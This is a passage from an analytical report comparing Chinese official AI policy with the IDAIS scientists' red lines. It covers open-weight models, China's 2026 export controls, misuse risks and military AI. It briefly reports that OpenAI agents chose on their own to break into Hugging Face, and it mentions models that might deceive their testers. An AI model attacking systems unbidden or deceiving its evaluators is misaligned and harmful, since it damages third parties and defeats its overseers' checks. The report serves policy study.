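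People at the conference told Graylin that they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its promises. Washington has also shown no interest in international control. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Equal rules would subject laboratories in both Hangzhou and San Francisco to inspection, and because Washington opposes such rules, Beijing has not yet had to say whether it would let inspectors in.

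## Development, capacity-building and opposition to containment

Chinese officials say much more about access to AI than about inspecting it. In their main international texts since October 2023, they have said that every country has an equal right to develop the technology and promised to help those that lack the means. The IDAIS signatories gave these subjects only a few sentences. The two sides disagree most directly over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The scientists wanted governments to be able to stop the most dangerous models from spreading, while Chinese officials promote open release abroad.

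### The right to develop AI

In the Global AI Governance Initiative, China argues that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. "Social system" is diplomatic shorthand for the difference between one-party states and democracies, so China is asking other governments not to judge its technology by its politics. China also objects to ideological lines and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and to technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain.

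The Initiative does not name the country it criticizes, but it appears to be aimed at the United States. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules the day before Xi announced the Initiative.

When Xi objected in Shanghai in July 2026 to "overstretching" national security, he was repeating an established complaint. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had used almost the same words in October 2025, when it accused the United States of overstretching national security, abusing export controls and applying its own law abroad. The accusation came after Washington added Chinese companies to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. Xi made his objection in the passage on keeping AI under human control, immediately after calling for measures against misuse, and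 so treated foreign restrictions as a security problem in their own right.

Beijing's case rests on fairness. Xi called AI an "invaluable asset that encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom" and warned against "creating new historical injustice". On this view, a few rich countries have no right to ration a technology that draws on everyone's knowledge. The "historical injustice" presumably refers to countries that industrialised late or under foreign rule and have been poorer ever since. By the same reasoning, a safety rule that preserves the leading countries' advantage is suspect even if its proponents are sincere.

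Officials apply the same reasoning to technical disputes. In 2026, American agencies warned about Chinese companies' use of distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. According to MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, distillation is a neutral method that American companies use too, and it helps developing countries close the gap. The spokesperson called the American position a "textbook example of double standards".

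Beijing also dismissed a September 2026 proposal by Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, that leading laboratories coordinate to slow their progress. The foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering", according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", as the consultancy Trivium China reports in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. In the same piece, Trivium's Kendra Schaefer argues that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. Her interpretation explains how the government could call for safeguards against AI "getting out of control" that month while refusing to discuss a slowdown.

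### From a UN resolution to Xi's pledges

China first won broad agreement on AI capacity-building at the United Nations in July 2024, when the General Assembly adopted by consensus China's non-binding resolution on international cooperation in the field. No country, including the United States, called for a vote. China followed the resolution with an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, and Xi lists both among the "international public goods" that China has provided.

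In the chair's statement of the 2026 World AI Conference, printed by Jiemian News, the Chinese hosts urged countries to keep implementing the resolution and to base projects on "the real needs of developing countries". They also said that progress towards the UN's development goals had seriously stagnated.

At the conference, Xi made three promises for the next five years. China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training and seminar programmes. It would set up centres for cooperation on applying AI with six groupings: BRICS, the African Union, the Arab League, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, and the regional bodies of South-East Asia (ASEAN) and Latin America and the Caribbean (CELAC). It would enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather.

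The training offer is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or ten per country if spread evenly over a hundred countries. MAZU may matter more to some recipients, because a weather service can use it without employing AI researchers. Xi did not promise computing power or any sum of money, and the planned centres focus on applying AI, which is cheaper to teach than training new models.

Xi's guests wanted more than training places. According to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026), President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan said that no country should remain merely a consumer of AI. Prime Minister Hun Manet of Cambodia asked for access to data infrastructure and tools adapted to local needs. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that computing power, data and expertise remain concentrated and that developing countries receive very little AI investment. Xi's training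 places address the shortage of expertise. The Global Fund for AI that Guterres has proposed would also cover data and affordable computing, according to Asia Society.

The planning agency's action plan, released at the same conference, includes a line about "contributing global public scientific goods to the Global South". In DigiChina's forum, Johanna Costigan argues that such offers matter a good deal to governments with no frontier laboratory at home, which is most governments. She adds that Washington may dismiss the language but is not its intended audience.

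### Dependence on Chinese technology

Critics mostly accept that developing countries need help, but ask what China gets in return. Schaefer describes WAICO, the organisation founded in Shanghai, as a way to push the Global South onto China's "AI stack" of chips, models and cloud services. She also sees the popularity of Chinese open-source tools as a rare opportunity to make other countries dependent on China, particularly while there are few cheap and open American alternatives. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that openness widens the market for Chinese AI chips and spreads Chinese technical standards abroad.

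The commerce ministry gave these critics some evidence in October 2026, when it proposed controls on exports of AI technology. In answers to journalists, reprinted in IT Home's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry promised "more convenience and support" for exports that WAICO members need for capacity-building, shared technology and joint rules. Any country may join WAICO, so China can deny that this makes it exclusive, but governments that want controlled Chinese technology now have a practical reason to join. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* had anticipated this a month earlier: "An institution that can spread a resource, though, can also meter it."

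Open-weight models are poorly suited to controlling users, though, because a downloaded model keeps working even if its maker cuts the user off. The same commentary gives two examples from rich countries. Rakuten AI 3.0, partly funded by the Japanese government and Japan's largest model at its launch in March 2026, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Beijing could not withdraw either model, but their makers depend on China for the next version. That dependence grows only as long as Chinese models keep improving and nobody else offers good alternatives.

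Politics places a firmer limit on the promise of equal rights. Costigan cites Taiwan, which is developing its own language model with local government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters to rely less on Chinese models. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that effort, whatever it says about respecting other cultures.

### Development in the scientists' statements

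The Oxford signatories of 2023 named capacity-building, along with global action and cooperation, as key to managing AI's risks and letting humanity share its benefits, but they did not elaborate. According to IDAIS, the signatories in Beijing in March 2024 asked for measures to keep the most dangerous technologies from spreading while "ensuring broad access to the benefits of AI technologies".

This differs from the official position more than it seems to, because countries can have access to AI's benefits even if very few of them have the technology. A hospital in Laos could use a model that runs in a closely regulated data centre abroad, but neither the hospital nor the Laotian government would have the model. In the Initiative, China claims that every country has a right to develop AI, which a small group of licensed developers would not satisfy. A signatory might reply that this right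 need not include the most dangerous systems, just as states that gave up nuclear weapons kept the right to nuclear power. The analogy is imperfect, since the same AI model can be both useful and dangerous.

The scientists' proposal to close global markets to states that fail a safety audit creates a similar difficulty. The Initiative condemns unilateral coercion. This penalty would follow from common rules, but that distinction might matter little to a country that failed the audit.

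Governments that followed the Venice request to keep AI safety separate from geostrategic competition would neither refuse safety talks over a trade dispute nor use safety as an excuse to hold back a rival. Chinese officials could easily agree to the second point.

### Silence on chip controls

None of the five IDAIS statements takes a position on American chip controls, although the signatories wanted to register large training runs by the amount of compute and to build verification into chips. This is probably because some signatories are American and others work for organisations that the controls harm. In early 2025 the United States added Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose leaders had signed in Beijing, to its Entity List. Opposing the controls would have made the text look like a Chinese position paper, and no Chinese signatory could safely have supported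 them.

Chinese specialists are more outspoken in private. Alvin Wang Graylin reports for Asia Society that his contacts at the 2026 conference complained more about export controls and blacklisting than about tariffs, and that their most frequent request was for Washington to take companies off its blacklists. Several saw the shortage of resources for testing as a sign of American motives, arguing that Washington would allow China more computing power if safety were a real priority.

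American supporters of the controls can answer that they are meant to cause a shortage, and that slower progress would also leave more time for safety research. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips are roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Graylin judges that the controls measurably hurt China, but that Chinese companies have adapted enough to make further tightening less worthwhile. Neither he nor his contacts offer evidence that Chinese laboratories would use additional chips for testing, and a company trying to catch up with OpenAI has an obvious reason to use them to build more capable models instead.

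Graylin does not name these contacts, so their complaints do not establish what Yao, Xue Lan or other signatories think. Someone who signed a text that omits chip controls may resent the controls, accept them or have left the subject to diplomats.

### Open-weight models

The Oxford signatories wanted governments to register open-source copies of powerful models, and the signatories of IDAIS's Beijing statement wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". A government can stop the distribution of an open-weight model only before publication, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The Beijing proposal therefore implies that a developer should keep some models closed, even if it would rather publish them and poorer countries would benefit.

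Xi set no such condition when he asked countries in July 2026 to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The conference chair was more careful, and wanted open-source ecosystems to develop "in a responsible manner", with protection for intellectual property and respect for "the independent choices of enterprises". The last phrase leaves the decision to publish with the company, whereas the scientists wanted the government to be able to overrule it.

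Other parts of the state have shown more concern. Sheehan and Singer found that version 2.0 of TC260's framework, from 2025, reflected growing worry about the abuse of open-source models. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the planning agency has since tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and the standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models. The Jamestown Foundation expects officials to consider "tiered governance" (分级管理), under which rules would depend on a model's risk. Tiers based on dangerous capabilities would resemble the scientists' thresholds, but officials have not yet said what would put a model in the top tier.

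Officials have strong reasons to tolerate openness in the meantime. Schaefer says roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese base models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that developers who build on Chinese technology may come to view China more favorably, at a time when American companies keep even their older models closed. Meinhardt and Nong's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) says the government contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models, but its support may not last.

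By the summer of 2026, there were signs that China might become less open with its AI models. Reuters reported in July that the commerce ministry had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. According to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, the participants were still discussing the scope, and the limits might apply only to future models. But heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin the same month that the government had not pressured them to close their models, and described Alibaba's more closed approach as a business decision.

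Transpacifica argues that Beijing already had the power to block open releases and did not use it, which shows that officials did not consider the risk serious enough. Tech Policy Press draws the same conclusion from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. This is reasonable evidence of what officials believed, but weak evidence that the models were safe. The regulator's mandatory assessments concentrate on content, and officials have little reason to act on dangerous abilities they do not measure.

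Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's policy. Based on China's handling of COVID-19, she expects the authorities would restrict access rather than share what had happened. The scientists would get the restriction on distribution they asked for, but without the exchange of information that was supposed to accompany it.

### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls that go well beyond large models. They would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of items that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. Of the AI items, six would be prohibited and 17 restricted, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*. In mid-November the changes were still a draft,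 and only the temporary duty to register transfers of the 40 technologies was binding.

The proposed ban on AI with powerful hacking abilities is the item closest to the scientists' red lines. According to Colville, China would also ban exports of models trained on "core data", meaning data whose leak could seriously threaten political security or the economy. The export ban would also cover frontier agents for military or sensitive government use and especially accurate systems for detecting cross-border deepfakes. Companies would need licences for the core technology of frontier models and agents, AI chip designs, large computing clusters and translation systems for languages spoken in China.

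The draft regulates how technology is transferred. The hypothetical model Heron would need a licence because of its size. If the ministries adopt the draft as the commerce ministry has explained it, what Heron's maker must do to supply a customer in Brazil would depend on how it delivers the model.

| How Heron reaches Brazil | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a paid online interface | Not an export of technology, so no licence |
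| On servers that the Chinese company owns abroad | An export, but possibly with an automatic licence |
| On the Brazilian customer's own servers | An export that needs a licence |
| As published weights that anyone can download | An export with an automatic licence; outside the controls once public |

Under an automatic licence, the company still has to apply, but the ministry says the company will in effect be able to export as soon as it has reported. The scientists' plan would cover all four routes equally because it is based on what a model can do. It would also apply earlier than any of them, when the developer plans the training run.

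Publishing weights, the route that is hardest to reverse, is therefore among the most lightly regulated. A Brazilian bank that receives Heron's weights under contract is a known customer, and the contract can forbid it to pass them on. Published weights are available to everyone, including people whom no government would license. If officials only wanted to stop dangerous models from spreading, they would have regulated publication more strictly than contract transfers. The leniency makes more sense as support for an industry and a foreign policy that both benefit from openness.

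The exemption for technology already in the public domain may speed up some releases. ChinaTalk points out that companies have an incentive to publish models above the thresholds before the rules become final.

The first known cases are DeepSeek and the developer MiniMax. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to the state broadcaster, announced that both had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people abroad had been using DeepSeek's models long before that. Both companies went through a temporary register, so their cases do not show how officials will handle licences later. Colville asks whether automatic licensing will mean little more than extra paperwork or become a new way to control open-source AI.

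### Safety and advantage in the controls

The commerce ministry presented the controls as a safety measure. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, its spokesperson said that AI able to generate and alter malicious code on its own could threaten "the shared security of humanity" in the hands of non-state groups. The Chinese-language answers also mention working with other countries to address the risks of AI technology's "proliferation and loss of control" (扩散和失控). The scientists' Beijing statement names the same two dangers. In a text about exports, *shikong* (失控, "loss of control") may also mean that the state loses control of who has the technology, and the ministry does not say which sense it intends.

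Much of the list has little to do with either danger. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that advanced chip designs, clusters of 10,000 AI chips and software that combines chips from different makers carry no risk of misuse. The software helps Chinese companies work around American chip controls. The article also points out that the draft restricts giving foreigners a model's weights but not letting them use the model online, which keeps them dependent on a Chinese provider. In this reading, China has built a switch it can use later. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, likewise thinks Beijing wants to make clear that it could shut off the flow.

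The draft's ranking criteria support this reading particularly well. According to ChinaTalk, the top-ten rankings that would bring a model under the controls include rankings of safety performance, so a model could be controlled for being unusually safe. That makes sense if the rule is meant to protect valuable inventions, but not if it is meant to guard against dangerous AI.

ChinaTalk attributes the controls on frontier models, chips and clusters mainly to the protection of intellectual property, and those on hacking tools and sensitive data mainly to state security. But it also quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security, so he may not regard these as separate purposes. HK01's approving commentary, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, calls the listed technologies the country's "core family assets" (核心家底) and says that China now has its own bargaining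 chips against American hardware controls. Its view of the controls' purpose is largely the same as the Indian critic's.

The timing also suggests that fear of AI escaping control was not the original motive. According to etnet, officials began preparing the revision in the first half of 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before Xi spoke of loss of control in Shanghai. Officials may have added or sharpened the items on hacking later, since lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng said the AI entries kept changing to follow the industry and take account of companies' concerns.

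The controls would bring policy closer to the scientists' position in one respect. If the ministries adopt the draft, the government will have a legal means of blocking a particular model's export, similar to the "levers" in the Beijing statement. But most of the conditions for restricting a model concern its size, ranking or training data, so an application would not necessarily reveal whether the model can deceive its testers. The ministry has promised to approve open-source releases almost automatically. The ban on hacking tools comes closest to the scientists' aim, but it was still a proposal in mid-November.

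The controls also weaken China's case against containment. Asia Society reports the sceptical view that Beijing may be copying the restrictions it condemns. Chinese companies must now disclose recipients and intended uses, and register a transfer when a foreign owner takes control of their technology. ChinaTalk links the registration requirement to Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but the deal was reversed after a Chinese security review. Under the new rules, moving a company's legal home abroad would not free it from Chinese control, which resembles the "long-arm jurisdiction" that the ministry accuses Washington of exercising.

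The ministry replies that the revision targets no particular country, follows international practice and leaves most AI technology free to export. The first point does distinguish the revision from American chip controls, which single out China. But Chinese diplomats can no longer object in principle to national security restrictions on AI technology, and have to argue instead that the United States restricts too much or for the wrong reasons.

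## Biological, chemical and cyber misuse

In October 2026, China proposed an export ban on AI with powerful hacking abilities, which covers what people abroad might do with a Chinese model. The IDAIS scientists also worry about misuse, and some observers, including Alvin Wang Graylin, think governments can agree on it more easily than on loss of control. Chinese official texts name most of the same dangers as the scientists, but they require much less of the companies that build the models.

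### Two of the Beijing red lines

In March 2024 the IDAIS signatories in Beijing ruled out AI systems that "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. They also said that no system should breach the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Those treaties bind governments, so the signatories presumably meant that no system should help anyone do what the treaties forbid.

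The word "substantially" implies a comparison, since a model that repeats a textbook adds little to what a reader could find in a library. Testers therefore measure how much better people do with a model than without it, and call the difference uplift. Suppose 20 of 100 volunteers complete a harmless stand-in task using only the internet, and 30 of another 100 complete it when they also have the model. The model has raised the success rate by half, but seven in ten people still fail. The signatories did not specify how much uplift is too much. They also mentioned only designing weapons, although making one also takes materials, equipment and practice.

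The red line on hacking forbids AI that can "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Because of the word "autonomously", a model does not cross the line if a criminal uses it to find a weakness and then breaks in himself. The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face in July 2026 came much closer to crossing it because they chose to attack, though it is debatable whether the damage was serious enough.

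### The London forecast

When the scientists met in London in April 2026, they were mainly worried about criminals. According to the English text published by Tsinghua AIR, they thought AI was "lowering the floor for who can cause harm, and raising the ceiling" on how much they can cause. They predicted that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level hacking abilities by about April 2027. They thought some damage was already likely but that urgent action could keep it from affecting a whole society.

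Their main evidence was that frontier systems could do coding work in hours that takes expert teams weeks. The systems could also find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

The forecast will be hard to score because the signatories did not say which state-level abilities they meant. Chinese test results from late 2025 are mixed. Concordia AI reports that CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. In one set of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT rated two of the models high risk and nine medium risk.

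Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other institutions tested seven frontier models on simulated networks with several computers and real defences, without giving the models a clear target. The models exploited some simple weaknesses, but none got past defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant threat.

Both findings can be right, because writing malicious code is only one step in an attack. Both are also old for this field, having come out before Anthropic revealed its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities alarmed governments in the spring of 2026.

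That June, the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, made a more cautious forecast, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The agencies expected the most advanced AI-assisted operations to remain limited to capable states, which have the resources to adapt models or build their own, while criminals and activists would use commercial or open-source tools to do more of what they already do. This makes the threat sound less sudden than the London forecast does, but the two are compatible because the London forecast covers only "certain" state-level abilities.

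The signatories wrote that biological misuse was "not far behind" but gave no date. They said that in two years AI systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them in answering open-ended questions and solving laboratory problems. Such tests measure knowledge, and the signatories claimed only that, as of mid-2025, AI could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work, which is much less than enabling a beginner to finish a dangerous project.

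The English statement and its official Chinese translation differ. The English version ends with "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This is probably a translator's slip, but neither pair of numbers is reliable as an estimate. The English version also calls for leading countries to develop "domestic capacity" to evaluate models. The Chinese uses *zizhu* (自主), which means independent or self-reliant and is common in official writing on technology. A Chinese official could take it as a reason to develop Chinese tests instead of accepting foreign ones.

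### The London requests

The London signatories said leading AI countries, particularly the United States and China, had a special responsibility to coordinate. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds of hacking ability. A model above a threshold would have to undergo tests before release, and its developer might have to delay it. They wanted a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

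Developers would first give the model to trusted defenders, who could fix the weaknesses it found. The developers would then check the identity of anyone who wanted to use its most dangerous abilities. Governments would protect critical infrastructure, share information about AI-assisted attacks and pay for long-term improvements, such as replacing old software.

The signatories considered delays especially important for open-weight models because their release cannot be reversed. Zhipu's two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3 that August followed the same logic, but the company made that decision alone.

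For biology, the signatories proposed several layers of protection:

- Developers should remove the most dangerous biological material from training data, train models to refuse harmful requests and monitor use.
- Governments should evaluate uplift themselves, under a system of tiers like the safety levels for biological laboratories.
- Companies that make genetic material to order should have to check their orders.
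- Governments should pay for detection and response, particularly in regions with weak biosecurity.

Removing dangerous material from the training data is one of the few protections that might survive the release of a model's weights, because the model will have learned less of that material even if someone removes its refusals. The signatories thought this might delay misuse but did not expect it to work forever.

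### The joint biosecurity statement of 2026

Two months before the London meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) asked for mandatory checks on orders of genetic material. They made the request in their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), which NTI says came out of a Track II dialogue in Beijing in November 2025. The co-chairs, Jaime Yassif of NTI and Dai Huaicheng, CACDA's secretary-general, signed the statement.

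CACDA is formally a non-governmental association, but the Foreign Ministry supervises it and former diplomats have led it. It is therefore closer to the state than the professors who sign IDAIS statements. Its signature does not commit the government, but the association is unlikely to sign something abroad that the ministry opposes.

The two organisations made seven requests to the international community. The most relevant to AI were for joint assessments of the risks where AI meets the life sciences, and for technical guardrails on AI tools for biology. They wanted companies to screen customers and the genetic sequences they order. However, they wanted the rules to be "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices", which leaves each government to decide how strict to be.

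NTI and CACDA also stated that nobody should ever create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. Immune systems might fail to recognise such organisms. This outright prohibition applies to biologists, but it resembles those the Beijing signatories wanted for AI. For AI, the two organisations asked for guardrails and did not say that any model should be prohibited.

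### Official warnings on biology and chemistry

TC260 warned that AI could lower the barriers to biological and chemical weapons well before CACDA did. The warning appeared in its first AI Safety Governance Framework, released on 9 September 2024, six months after the Beijing red lines. The committee wrote the framework to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a copy circulated by a European standards project. TC260 also advised developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of their training data, 19 months before the London signatories asked for much the same thing.

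Version 2.0, in September 2025, covered catastrophic risks in more depth. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the drafters were concerned about loss of control over dangerous knowledge, and about the ethical risks of research as biological information becomes easier to obtain. "Loss of control" here means that the knowledge spreads to the wrong people, not that an AI system disobeys.

The central government's own publications say less about biology. On 27 November 2025, the State Council Information Office issued a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals (those with both peaceful and military uses) "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI believes this was the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight the danger. The white paper's sections on biological, nuclear and cyber issues did not mention risks from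 AI.

Concordia AI suggests that the drafters may have wanted to advertise a workshop on AI and chemical safety, which China had recently held with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The organisation also inspects chemical plants and gives governments a place to discuss new risks, and biology has no equivalent. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University who wrote about AI and biosafety that year, pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no legally binding way to verify compliance. She warned that models with their safety measures removed could make bioterrorism easier, and wanted more cooperation through the UN.

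Concordia AI reported on 10 September 2026 that the Cyberspace Administration had since flagged risks from combining AI with biology, alongside loss of control. This matters more than a warning from TC260 alone, because the Cyberspace Administration can write rules that companies must follow. By late 2026, however, no known rule had followed from the warning.

### Official warnings on hacking

Officials have written more about hacking. TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua. In the preface, TC260 says that AI has made cyberattacks more automated, larger in scale and more intelligent, which will change the balance between attackers and defenders. It adds that as AI becomes more connected to the physical world, harm can spread there from computer networks.

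The same month, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed hacking with AI as the second of six risks. According to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, he wrote that AI had greatly reduced the skill and money needed for an attack. He expected a new phase in which attackers find weaknesses on an industrial scale and AI is used against AI. This is close to the London forecast. But Chen named two American models, Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of the change, and his fourth risk was that "relevant countries" use national security as an excuse to block others' technological progress.

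The clearest official request to companies appears in the chair's statement from the World AI Conference of July 2026, which Jiemian News published. The chair warned that frontier AI could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and asked "global leading AI enterprises" to do their research prudently, give their models "necessary guardrails" and deploy them safely. London signatories had named similar targets three months earlier, including hospitals, water supplies and power grids. However, the chair set no test that a model must pass and did not ask companies to delay releases until defenders had prepared. It is also unclear whether "global leading AI enterprises" includes Chinese companies as well as the American ones whose models were causing the most alarm.

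The chair also called for joint action against terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals who misuse AI. The wording nearly repeats a clause in the Global AI Governance Initiative, so the official position on terrorist use of AI predates the scientists' red lines and has barely changed since.

### How far agreement on misuse goes

Misuse is an attractive subject for diplomacy because no government defends terrorists, and because officials can discuss it without settling whether AI could develop aims of its own. In February 2026, scholars from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy met in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue to discuss misuse by non-state groups. The report that followed, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), has chapters on differences of perception and on whether China and the United States can contain the risk.

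Companies may also find misuse easier to work on. In May 2026 Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. But in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Better refusals may not be enough if models become much more capable.

There is less agreement on what counts as misuse. Chen put political rumours and deepfakes spread by "hostile forces" first among his six risks, ahead of hacking. China's cyberspace authorities began a national campaign against AI abuses in April 2026. According to MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026), by July they had also deleted more than six million posts, closed over 26,000 accounts and removed nine open-source datasets. The London signatories might welcome a regulator that can take a dataset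 offline, because they wanted governments to secure the most dangerous data on pathogens. But the scale of the deletions suggests that the campaign mainly targeted content.

It is also unclear who counts as a third party. The London signatories covered only non-state actors, whom the Chinese version defines as people acting without government authorisation. This limit made the text easier for people from rival countries to sign, but governments often disagree about whether a hacking group works for a state. Chinese officials could read an American report of a criminal attack from China as an accusation against their government.

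Remedies such as delaying open-weight releases and checking users' identities would restrict the openness that Chinese officials promote abroad. Sharing information about weaknesses is also risky, because a government that learns of a flaw before it is fixed can use it to spy.

Some Chinese experts also distrust the United States, which is asking for cooperation. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some ask why the United States presents itself as the leader on AI safety when it has no basic federal law on AI. Others say that if Washington were worried, it would regulate its own companies first. By contrast, a group of Chinese authors whose views Concordia AI summarised in May 2026 cited Mythos as a reason for the two countries to lead together, arguing that only they had the resources to do so.

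These difficulties mostly concern hacking. Both governments conduct cyber operations and want to keep that ability, but both have renounced biological weapons by treaty. Screening orders for genetic material would be a small burden and would not require either government to reveal anything about its AI models. President Trump and a senior State Department official also expressed support in 2025 for using AI to help verify the Biological Weapons Convention, and Concordia AI saw possible common ground between this idea and Xiao's proposals. The two governments may therefore find it easier to agree on actual duties in biology, even though hacking is the more urgent threat and takes up more space in official texts.

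### What binds Chinese developers

The table sets the scientists' main requests beside the nearest official wording.

| Scientists' request | Nearest official Chinese text | Adoption by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI that substantially helps design weapons of mass destruction | TC260 on weapons knowledge and training data | Danger named; filtering of data recommended |
| No AI that can carry out serious cyberattacks alone | TC260 and the Cyberspace Administration on models that attack real systems | Danger named; export ban proposed |
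| Tests of hacking ability before release, with delays if needed | Chair's statement on guardrails and safe deployment | Guardrails recommended; no mandatory delay |
| Identity checks for the most dangerous abilities | No clear counterpart | Absent |
| Shared information about AI-assisted attacks | Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025 on threat information | Recommended |
| Mandatory checks on orders of genetic material | None in the known AI texts; CACDA supports them | Absent |

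Hacking is a crime in China whatever tools the hacker uses, and operators of critical infrastructure have a legal duty to protect their systems. AI developers have fewer duties. The 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to prevent content that endangers national security, according to the Jamestown Foundation. A company whose public chatbot explained how to make a weapon would probably break them. But the measures do not require the company to test whether its model has such knowledge, and neither the amended Cybersecurity Law nor TC260's voluntary framework adds this requirement.

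Two measures in preparation could change this. The planned mandatory safety standard for AI agents might require developers to stop agents from attacking outside systems. The proposed export ban would also be binding, but a company could still offer the same model to customers in China.

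## Military AI, autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Governments can easily condemn terrorists who misuse AI because doing so doesn't limit their own armed forces. The IDAIS scientists have also proposed few limits on those forces. None of their five statements sets rules for autonomous weapons or for AI in nuclear command, the system through which leaders learn of an attack and order nuclear strikes. China's government has taken public positions on both. Its diplomats submitted a paper on autonomous weapons to a UN conference in December 2016, almost seven years before the Oxford statement.

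### What Chinese scientists have said about weapons

The scientists came closest to addressing this subject in Beijing in March 2024. According to IDAIS, the signatories said that international coordination during the Cold War "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". They cited nuclear weapons as a precedent but made no requests of nuclear-armed states.

Two of the Beijing red lines could in principle apply to armies. The line on weapons of mass destruction concerns the ability of "actors" to design them, a term that includes government weapons laboratories. The line on cyberattacks covers every AI system, so read literally it would forbid armies from owning an agent that can carry out a seriously damaging attack by itself. The signatories did not draw this conclusion, and in London two years later they limited their warning to non-state groups.

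The signatories had practical reasons to avoid the subject. They come from countries that are military rivals, and a Chinese professor would take a considerable risk by criticising People's Liberation Army (PLA) programmes. Governments were also discussing autonomous weapons in a UN forum already.

Zeng Yi has been more direct when speaking for himself. At the Security Council in July 2023, he called for sufficient and responsible human control over all weapons that use AI. He added that humans should always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping accepted a similar principle 16 months later in a meeting with President Biden.

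According to Concordia AI, the report that Zeng co-led for the World Internet Conference in 2025 treated AI as a danger to strategic stability, the balance that discourages nuclear powers from striking first. Its proposed joint limits on AI in weapons work go further than anything in the IDAIS texts and would require governments to restrict their own arsenals.

Several well-known open letters signed by Chinese scientists mention war, but signing them did not commit the scientists to positions on weapons. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which Zeng signed, compares the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war but contains no proposal to change nuclear forces. The letter he signed that year calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was about training models. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, but this did not commit them to a ban on AI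 that can launch nuclear weapons, because its organisers mention such a ban only as an example.
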